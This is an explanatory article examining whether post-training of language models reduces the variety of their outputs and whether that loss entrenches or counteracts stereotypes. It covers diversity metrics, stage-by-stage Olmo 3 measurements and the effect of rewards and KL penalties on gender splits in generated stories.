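# Does post-training fix stereotypes in language models by reducing the variety of their outputs?

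## What post-training does, and how variety and stereotypes are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text, producing a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Researchers have found that assistants usually give less varied answers than the base models they come from, and that assistants still reproduce stereotypes about women, ethnic minorities and other groups. The first finding might explain the second, because training that favours a few typical answers might also favour the typical nurse and the typical engineer. Whether that explanation holds depends on what each kind of training does to a model's probabilities,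 and on how variety and stereotypes are defined.

### From base model to assistant

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures this as a tree in which every opening branches into all its possible continuations and a single answer is one path. One story about an engineer therefore reveals little about the model, but a hundred stories from the same prompt show roughly which kinds of story are likely. The results also depend on the "temperature", a sampling setting that favours the likelier tokens when low and gives the rest more of a chance when high, so a comparison between two stages of training needs the same temperature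 at both.

Pretraining penalizes the model at each token, and the penalty is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 80% of comparable passages about engineers go on to describe a man, a well-fitted base model will make about 80% of its engineers men. Much of the evidence on later stages comes from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published a copy after every stage of training. The Olmo 3 base model was trained on about six trillion tokens.

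Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same penalty to a much smaller collection of example answers, so the probabilities move towards the frequencies in those examples. How much variety survives depends on the collection. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two lines of Olmo 3 models. The line trained to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models lost more variety during SFT than the line trained on examples from a wider range of sources.

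In preference training, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the better kind more likely instead of trying to match frequencies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate model and raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. With either method, a modest but consistent preference among the judges can produce a large difference in probability.

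The last stage for many recent models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, for instance by running code or comparing a number, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues traced part of the lost variety to the disappearance of wrong answers, which is harmless, and the rest to real narrowing among correct ones. These checks don't assess details such as the sex of an engineer in a story, so any change RLVR makes to such stories is a side effect.

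### Lean, spread and stereotype

A model's lean is the answer or social group that its outputs favour on average. Its spread is how much its outputs vary across many samples from the same prompt. Diversity loss is a fall in spread between a base model and its post-trained version. A stereotype is a generalised association between a social group and a trait, role or opinion.

Lean has to be measured against a baseline, such as equal shares, the actual workforce or people's beliefs about the workforce, and the choice matters. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) had ten post-trained models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only 5, so by head count the models leaned towards women. Yet the ranking of occupations from most male to most female matched people's stereotypes about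 jobs more closely than it matched labour statistics. A stereotype about engineers is partly a contrast with other occupations, such as nursing, and that contrast can remain when the share of women rises generally.

A model can also portray a group unfairly by leaving it out. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as giving something less emphasis than it would have in a better alternative that does less to repeat an unjust social or historical pattern. The alternative has to be reasonable, so a summary does not erase anyone's nationality if the original document never mentioned it. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) looks for missing groups by asking a model to name people in various professions. A second model labels each name by nationality, ethnicity and region, and the researchers compute the entropy of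 the labels, which is low when a few groups account for most of the names.

A model can also include a group but tie it to fixed traits, as when women appear in hospital stories only as nurses. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy of harms, lists this kind of stereotyping separately from erasure. The distinction makes sense because stories can include equal numbers of men and women and still show the women only as nurses.

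A model can also portray a group's members as all alike. It might write about Asian Americans often and kindly, yet give them much the same life every time. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, use the term homogeneity bias when a model portrays one group's members as more similar to each other than another's. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) reported this bias in ChatGPT's portrayals of African, Asian and Hispanic Americans. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) attributes this to the training penalty, arguing that it rewards the likelier answer over a range of acceptable ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model minimises the penalty by matching the range in its training text.

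In practice, the three harms reinforce one another. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) describes how stereotypes take hold when a group is rarely shown in its full variety, and then reduce that variety further. The paper places both erasure and stereotyping mainly at the level of distributions rather than single texts. For example, one story about a male engineer is unobjectionable, but there is a pattern if the engineer is male in all of a hundred stories.

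### Measuring spread

Where outputs fall into clear categories, a simple measure of spread is the chance that two outputs, drawn at random, belong to different categories. If the categories have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that both draws land in the same category is the sum of the squared shares, and the measure is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

Ecologists call this measure the Gini–Simpson index and use it to describe the mix of species in a habitat. Researchers who study how alike the members of a group appear call it "probability of differentiation", and *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to one-word or one-phrase completions by GPT-4. The measure is 0 when all outputs are the same. Its maximum is 0.5 with two categories and rises with more categories, so values are comparable only when researchers sort the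 outputs in the same way.

Whole stories are harder to sort, so most researchers compare them using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two of these lists as arrows and compares their directions. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) measures variety by averaging 1 minus the cosine similarity over every pair of stories that a model wrote from one prompt. Karouzos and colleagues use the same average with a different embedding model.

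The two measures are closely related. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the average distance between pairs is Rao's quadratic entropy. If the distance is 1 for two outputs in different categories and 0 for two in the same category, this average equals the chance that two outputs differ in category.

Embedding distances are harder to interpret, though. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, scored 0.70 to 0.72. Two stories about engineers will therefore score as fairly similar whatever else they contain, so a high score proves little without a reference point, such as a set of human answers. An average over whole stories can also hide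 the feature being studied, because a hundred stories may differ in plot, setting and style even if every engineer in them is a man.

Different set-ups can produce opposite results. Karouzos and colleagues found that embedding distance fell from the base model to the final assistants across 15 tasks, and *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a fall at every stage of the older OLMo 2, using a measure that doesn't need embeddings. Gadhia and colleagues studied Olmo 3 models of the same size as those Karouzos and colleagues used, but found that embedding distance mostly rose after post-training in stories about workers. The prompts may account for some of this difference, because the base model received the opening of a text to complete and the later versions received an instruction. A claim that post-training "reduces variety" is therefore incomplete without the task and the measure.

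### A hundred engineers

Suppose a base model writes 100 stories about an engineer, and 80 of the engineers are men and 20 are women. The squares of the shares, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to 0.68, so the chance that two randomly chosen engineers differ in sex is 0.32. The table compares this model with three hypothetical post-trained versions.

| Model | Men among 100 engineers | Chance that two differ | Lean |
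|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 0.32 | towards men |
| Version A | 100 | 0 | entirely men |
| Version B | 50 | 0.50 | none |
| Version C | 0 | 0 | entirely women |

Versions A and C have the same spread but opposite leans. All the engineers are men in A and none are in C, so the stereotype of the male engineer is absolute in A and absent from these stories in C. A researcher who knew only that spread had fallen from 0.32 to 0 could not tell which had happened. The lean can also change while spread stays the same, since a version with 20 men would score 0.32 again.

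Models from 2024 came close to version C. Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024), in *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, collected 100 "inspiring" stories for each of 20 professions from four models. About 80% of software engineers in the United States were men, but men made up only 1% of the software engineers in stories by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0% in those by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus also made every butcher and every farmer a man, compared with 72% to 73% in the labour statistics. Its spread within each of these three jobs was therefore zero. Yet pooling its engineers and butchers gives half women and half men, the highest spread the measure allows, even though the job alone determines each character's sex. Spread therefore has to be measured within each prompt, and stereotypes by comparing prompts.

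Whether post-training raises or lowers the spread also depends on how many women the base model writes. Gadhia and colleagues found that by the end of post-training the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the base model. Applying that factor to the imaginary base model would raise the number of women from 20 to about 44 and the spread from 0.32 to 0.49. If the base model had written 60 women instead, the same factor would raise the number to about 82 but lower the spread from 0.48 to 0.29.

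### When uniform answers are welcome

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variation depends on what a task is for, and distinguishes four contexts. Where the aim is factual correctness, answers should agree, because a question such as "What is the capital of France?" has only one correct answer. Safety also calls for uniformity, because a refusal to explain how to build a weapon does little good if rewording the request gets around it. Variety helps with creative work and open questions, where the user wants ideas to choose from. It also helps with the representation of people, because a model that always falls back on the same kind of person leaves out or caricatures the others.

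A single question can involve several of these aims. Dhingra gives the example of a user asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The model should give the same facts about drug interactions and avoid dangerous doses every time, but it should offer a broad range of treatments. Training does not separate these aims cleanly, because it adjusts one set of probabilities for everything the model writes. Dhingra cites evidence that methods that make models safer can also reduce demographic and cultural variety. The unexpectedness a novelist wants is also different from fair representation, which requires covering the range of people. For example, a model could write a hundred original plots that are all about male engineers.

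Dhingra treats both erasure and stereotyping as failures of homogeneity. That description doesn't fully fit the engineer example. The base model's 80 men and 20 women are varied but lean clearly toward men, and version C's engineers are completely uniform without showing the usual stereotype. The framework focuses on when variation is desirable and leaves aside its sources, including the stages of training.

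### The causal question

The causal question is whether a post-trained model would give fewer stereotyped answers if it had kept its base model's variety and its training had otherwise been the same. Rios-Sialer argues that reducing variety entrenches stereotypes, because a model that keeps only the dominant patterns in its data leaves out people who rarely appear in that data. Many researchers instead assume that post-training reduces the biases a model learned in pretraining, although Gadhia and colleagues call the direct evidence mixed. A third view is that stereotypes come from pretraining, and post-training changes how they appear in a model's answers without removing the underlying associations.

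## How much variety post-training removes, and at which stage

Whether diversity loss could explain stereotypes depends partly on how large the loss is and which kind of training causes it. The first observers blamed RLHF. Later measurements showed that SFT can remove most of the variety before preference training begins, and that the amount lost depends heavily on the training examples and the task.

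### Early reports of mode collapse

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied nearly every time that there is no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The training had therefore done more than strengthen the base model's first choice. Raising the temperature did not restore useful variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense before any sensible alternative appeared.

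Janus at first attributed all this to RLHF, then added a correction that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, identified the method as fine-tuning on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. It also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the fixation on 97 was gone. The reply suggests this is because RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model's probabilities, while ordinary fine-tuning does not.

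One commenter objected that the reply measured uncertainty over the next token, which can stay high while whole texts become alike. A model whose stories all end at a wedding party may still have many ways to word what comes before. The commenter also found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive than text-davinci-002 when writing poetry. A 2024 paper by Robert Kirk and colleagues supported the case against RLHF. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to a single prompt and across answers to different prompts.

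### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained these models, so outsiders could not tell the stages apart, but they can with Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, which cover summarization, coding, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions about values. Each model has seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

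One of the 13 is the base model. Three belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The remaining six, called RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much embedding distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

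| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure for SFT is easy to misread because the Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That model had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. A second round of SFT, on about 2.2 million further examples from a broader set of sources, raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level, and DPO then reversed the recovery. The broader examples are the obvious explanation for the recovery, but Karouzos and colleagues note that retraining any collapsed model may restore some variety.

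DPO probably had a small effect in the Think line because SFT had already made the model's answers similar. When the preferred and rejected answers are close together, DPO has little to push apart. The Instruct model's answers still varied somewhat when DPO began, and they lost much more variety during DPO than the Think model's did. The two lines also used different preference pairs, so the study doesn't show whether SFT or DPO would remove more variety from the same starting point.

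The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the Instruct line lost 8% of the base model's variety by the end of SFT and another 48% in DPO. On the coding test HumanEval, the figures were 73% and 4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised variety by 21% and RLVR then removed 37%.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but it also changed the model much less in other ways. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. When another language model compared stories with the base model's, it preferred RL-Zero's about half the time and those of the final Think and Instruct models 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning on its own can therefore leave story writing almost unchanged,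 but this result doesn't show that developers could build a good assistant and still keep 93% of the variety.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes answers uniform. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning passage, which forced an immediate answer, and concluded that this recovered no variety on any task. Their results support that conclusion for most tasks, but for summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The judge preferred these summaries to a reference summary only 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so much of the extra variety may come from bad summaries.

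### Similar meanings in different words

Embedding distance shows that answers became more alike, but not in what respect. Karouzos and colleagues measured wording separately by counting distinct sequences of one to five tokens across the 16 answers and adjusting for length. On story prompts, the final Think model's stories were more similar than the base model's (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20), but their wording was more varied (the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80).

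This is the pattern the forum commenter described, in which a model can still choose among several phrasings at each token, but most of the choices lead to much the same content. Part of the rise in the wording score may come from less repetition. A model that repeats itself within one story also scores low, and *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported that base models were more prone to such loops.

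A further measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. The researchers compute the cosine similarity of every pair among the 16 answers, arrange the results in a square table and divide every entry by 16. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λ₁₆, add up to 1 and show how the answers divide among independent directions of meaning. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

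The measure equals 1 if all the answers are identical and 16 if no two have anything in common. It equals 2 if half the answers are copies of one text and the other half are copies of an unrelated text. The average fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final assistants, and from 6.9 to 2.6 on stories.

These Vendi scores can be much lower than the number of different ideas. If every pair among 16 answers had a similarity of 0.70, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues measured between different ideas, the score would be only about 3.9, even if all 16 ideas were different. They used another embedding model, so the similarity between different ideas may differ in the Olmo 3 study. The Vendi score and the distance measure also use the same embeddings, so the fall in one doesn't independently confirm the fall in the other.

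The contradiction measure uses a classifier that estimates how likely it is that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, the researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, then subtract the average across all pairs from 1. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, a score of 1 means they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications.

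These measures matter most for PRISM, a collection of prompts on values and contested topics. On PRISM, embedding distance fell by 78% in both lines, from 0.41 to 0.09, and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. The contradiction score fell much less, from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the Instruct score as a sign that the model's answers converged in stance as well as in form. They leave open whether the Think model's answers still represent several positions or are merely inconsistent.

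A difference of about 0.1 is weak evidence for such a large claim. The classifier compares sentences by position, such as the first sentence of each answer, so two answers that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot tell which perspectives disappeared. A fall of 78% could mean that minority views vanished, or that every answer now lists the same views in the same balanced format. Opinion surveys can better distinguish these two possibilities because every answer has a fixed label.

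### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers, to estimate how much of the lost variety came only from the disappearance of wrong answers. Any drop in distance that remains among the correct answers is a loss of variety that the disappearance of wrong answers doesn't explain.

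The table applies this to the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
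| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give slightly lower shares for most of these tasks: 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for format instructions and under 10% for HumanEval. They give 38% for MBPP, but 38% is the part due to wrong answers according to the averages in their table, so they may have swapped the two parts in the text.

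The HumanEval result is less reassuring than it looks. The correct-answer average includes only problems with at least two correct answers out of 16. The base model solved few problems, so its average probably comes mostly from easy ones, where correct programs tend to look alike. A comparison of program structure also found that the final Think model's correct solutions were somewhat more alike than the base model's.

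Preference training can still increase the number of different good answers a model gives. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that preference-tuned models were less varied overall but more varied when only outputs above a quality threshold counted. This can happen even if the good answers become more alike. Suppose a base model and an assistant each write 16 answers. The base model writes two good answers, which differ completely, and the assistant writes 15 good answers of four kinds. Two good answers picked at random from the assistant are more likely to match, but a user who reads all 16 finds four different good answers instead of two.

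Neither method is easy to apply to stereotypes. A story about a male engineer is not a wrong answer that can be filtered out, and a hundred such stories would all pass a quality threshold if each was well written.

Uniform answers do the most damage when the favoured answer is a bad one. Karouzos and colleagues offer some evidence on this from majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4, because nearly all the Think model's answers already agreed. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy, which the researchers attribute to models settling on the misconception that each question invites. They conclude that diversity collapse amplifies errors, but their figures support this only weakly. Voting lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for the base model, 1.7 for the Think model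 and 0.1 for the Instruct model. If collapse were the main cause, the base model should have lost much less than the other two.

### Limits of the Olmo 3 evidence

All the stage-by-stage figures come from models of one family and one size, trained on data that one institute put together. Other developers use different examples and preference judgements, and the difference between Think and Instruct suggests that such choices affect the stage at which variety is lost. Think and Instruct ended with almost the same amount of variety, which might point to a common lower limit, but they share their first round of SFT, so the two results are not fully independent.

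The sampling settings are a smaller concern. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. At its recommended settings, the base model's average embedding distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323. The main comparison therefore understated the base model's usual variety by about an eighth, which is small compared with a fall of more than 60%. They did not repeat the test with the assistants, so the size of the gap at higher temperatures is unknown.

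A more serious reason for caution is that Gadhia and colleagues reported a rise in embedding distance for stories about workers, while story writing was among the tasks on which Karouzos and colleagues found the largest falls in variety. The 62% figure should not be applied to stories about nurses and engineers until someone runs both sets of prompts under the same conditions.

### Different models, similar answers

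Variety can also shrink across models, if assistants from different companies give the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, with 50 answers per request, and reported 25 of the models in detail. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

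In the study's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found a river in 90% of them. They dispute how much this proves, because the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time and Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. The threshold of 0.8 is also easier to reach than it seems, because 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas exceed it. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this.

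*Artificial Hivemind* did not measure how much each model changed from its base version, which is the more important gap for the question of post-training. Jiang and colleagues leave open why the models converge, and list pretraining data, alignment, memorization and contamination with other models' outputs as possible causes. If base models already give similar outputs, post-training may have added little to the convergence.

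They did find one way preference training might contribute to the loss of variety. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, the models that predict human judgements in RLHF. The scores tracked human ratings less well when answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training on its scores can make that answer more common. They did not train any models on these scores, so the effect on variety is an inference.

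### Newer chatbots and web search

Diversity loss has not grown steadily with each generation of models. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025. They put 155 topics into 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, and used a language model to split the answers into about 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that implied each other and calculated the effective number of different claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would give the same entropy. They trimmed the samples so that each covered a similar share of what its system would eventually produce, because a more varied system needs a larger sample to reach the same share.

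Newer versions were generally more varied than older ones in three of the four model families, with Qwen the exception. Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 made the largest gains over their predecessors. GPT-5 scored highest of any model, with an effective 2,621 claims per topic, but the top 40 pages of a Google search contained 3,110, which is 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the same figures put it about 16% lower.

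This trend doesn't contradict the losses in Olmo 3. Wright and colleagues tested no base models, so newer systems may have lost less variety in post-training or started with more. They also measured variety across 200 differently worded requests, whereas Karouzos and colleagues repeated the same request. A model could answer each wording differently and still give nearly the same answer every time a user repeats one of them. Larger models were also less varied than smaller ones, so the losses in a seven-billion-parameter model may understate those in the largest assistants.

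Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages to see whose accounts the claims reflected. For five of eight countries, the claims about national figures and events covered significantly more of the content in the English articles than in the local-language ones, and no country showed the reverse. The prompts were in English, which probably contributed to the imbalance. Even so, a model can make thousands of different claims about a country and still draw mainly on what outsiders have written about it.

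## The view that losing variety entrenches stereotypes

According to this argument, losing variety entrenches stereotypes because post-training strengthens majority associations that the model learned from its training text. That text describes more female nurses than male ones, for example, and a base model reproduces this pattern along with the exceptions. Post-training then favours answers that raters find familiar or that most raters approve of, which makes the most likely answers even more likely and the rest less likely. A model that used to write nurses as women seven times in ten may end up doing so nearly every time.

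Rios-Sialer defends a broad version of this view, in which generative models would lose minority patterns even if their training data reflected the world perfectly. But Rios-Sialer also describes post-training as a second round of homogenization that works partly against the first, because developers use it to suppress harmful tendencies from pretraining. A developer could therefore train a model to give uniform answers that oppose a stereotype. Whether reducing variety entrenches the stereotype depends on what the training rewards.

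### How rewards change a 70/30 split

When developers train a model with rewards, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that it keeps writing fluent text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model, dividing each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios.

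The divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the starting model makes 70% of nurses women and 30% men. A trained model that wrote only female nurses would have a divergence of ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, and one that wrote only male nurses would have a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. Dropping the minority therefore increases the divergence much less than dropping the majority does.

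Training then looks for the probabilities that maximize

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence,

where β sets how weak the tie to the starting model is. (Some papers define β the other way round, but all values here follow this definition.) The starting model is usually the one that comes out of SFT, but the nurse example uses a base model for simplicity. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the solution, which earlier researchers had derived:

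P(answer) = P_base(answer) × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z.

Z is the sum of the products P_base × exp(β × reward) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when comparing two answers, which leaves a simpler rule:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × difference in reward).

Reward training with a KL penalty has the same form as updating a belief on new evidence, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* recommends this reading and warns that standard reward training makes a model's outputs collapse.

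Reward training sharpens the odds between answers only if their rewards differ. In the nurse example, "a female nurse" and "a male nurse" each count as a single answer, with odds of 7 to 3. If both earn the same reward, the multiplier on those odds is exp(0) = 1, so the split stays at 70/30 for any β.

Now suppose that raters prefer typical answers, so that the reward includes α × ln P_base, where α is the strength of that preference. The solution is then proportional to P_base raised to the power 1 + αβ. If αβ is 1, training squares the base probabilities, and women make up 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of the nurses. If αβ is 3, the power is 4 and the share is 97%.

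The same formula can also reverse the pattern. If stories about male nurses score one point higher than stories about female nurses, the odds that a nurse is a man are multiplied by exp(β). Women then make up 24% of nurses when β is 2, and about 1.5% when β is 5. The last column of the table shows the measure of spread used in the example of the hundred engineers.

| What training rewards | Women among nurses | Chance that two nurses differ in sex |
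|---|---|---|
| Neither sex (same as the base model) | 70% | 0.42 |
| Typical answers, power 2 | 84% | 0.26 |
| Typical answers, power 4 | 97% | 0.06 |
| Men, by 1 point, β = 2 | 24% | 0.36 |
| Men, by 1 point, β = 5 | 1.5% | 0.03 |

The fourth power and the strong reward for men both remove almost all variety but produce opposite leans, as in versions A and C of the engineer example. A reward that opposes the stereotype doesn't have to reduce variety. At a β of about 0.85, the one-point advantage for men would split the nurses evenly between men and women, giving the highest possible spread. Only a stronger push would make the nurses uniform again. Dierking and colleagues observed this dependence on the reward when they trained copies of the same model towards opposite sides of value conflicts. The trained side became dominant even where the base model had leaned the other way.

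The formula describes the best possible solution, which a real training run may never reach. It applies to RLHF and DPO, which aim at the same target, and to RLVR when developers keep the KL penalty. It doesn't apply to SFT, which removed far more variety than DPO did in the Think line of Olmo 3. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's outputs and can raise or lower variety towards the level in the target data. SFT would therefore raise the share of women among nurses from 70% to 97% only if its examples overrepresented women as nurses. They might do so if another post-trained model wrote them.

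### Whether raters reward the typical answer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters do reward typicality. They cite psychology research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process. They call the resulting preference typicality bias and consider it a fundamental cause of mode collapse, because it would persist even if developers predicted the raters' judgements perfectly.

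To test this, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, then calculated each answer's probability under two large base models. Raters tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

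These estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the two were interchangeable, the values would be large enough for the argument. With an α of 0.57, a β of about 1.8 would square the base probabilities, and a β of about 5.3 would raise them to the fourth power. But if two 200-token stories differ only in one choice between "her" and "his", their averages differ by only 1/200 of the full difference, so the power is 1 + αβ/200. If β is 10, the share of female nurses rises from 70% to only about 70.5%. If β is 1,000, which some reinforcement learning set-ups use, it rises to about 96%. The same preference among raters could therefore have a negligible or decisive effect, depending on how loosely developers tie the model to its starting point.

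The test also doesn't show why raters preferred the more probable answers. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and base models may assign the clearer one a higher probability, in which case α partly measures quality. More importantly for stereotypes, the pairs didn't isolate the effect of how answers portray social groups. Raters who like familiar phrasing might not care whether a nurse is a man or a woman, or might mark down a story that seems clichéd.

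The argument is strongest where answers are otherwise equally good. *Verbalized Sampling* describes typicality as a tie-breaker, and this applies naturally to stories, since one about a male nurse is no worse than one about a female nurse. If two stories are otherwise equal, even a weak preference for the familiar one determines which one training favours. An experiment could test this directly by asking raters to compare stories that differ only in the character's sex or ethnicity.

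### Whether training discards minority preferences

Training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a slim majority of raters prefer, so variety can be lost even if raters don't share a taste for typical text. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start with a case in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. If developers maximize the reward without a penalty, the model will always give the first answer. Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a model almost completely disregards a minority preference.

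A KL penalty reduces this effect by an amount that depends on β, the weight on reward relative to the penalty. RLHF usually assumes that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, the difference is 0.04. If the model initially gives both answers equally often, training with a β of 1 produces a 51/49 split, while a β of 10 produces about 60/40 and a β of 100 about 98/2.

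The penalty also carries over the base model's bias. If 70% of raters prefer the story about a female nurse, and the base model already writes 70% of its nurses as women, the two odds multiply. Even with a β of 1, the result is 84% women, which is higher than both the raters' preference and the base model's rate. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model matches the raters' preferences perfectly. They show that replacing KL divergence with related measures doesn't remove it.

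*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximizing the average reward, and that the KL penalty only resists it. The two accounts differ mainly in what they count as a failure. Xiao and colleagues want the model to give each answer as often as raters prefer it, which a tight penalty prevents by preserving the base model's bias. The other paper is about outcomes disappearing, which a tight penalty helps to prevent. Both extremes risk stereotyping, because a tight penalty retains the associations from pretraining and a loose one lets small preferences among raters dominate the outputs.

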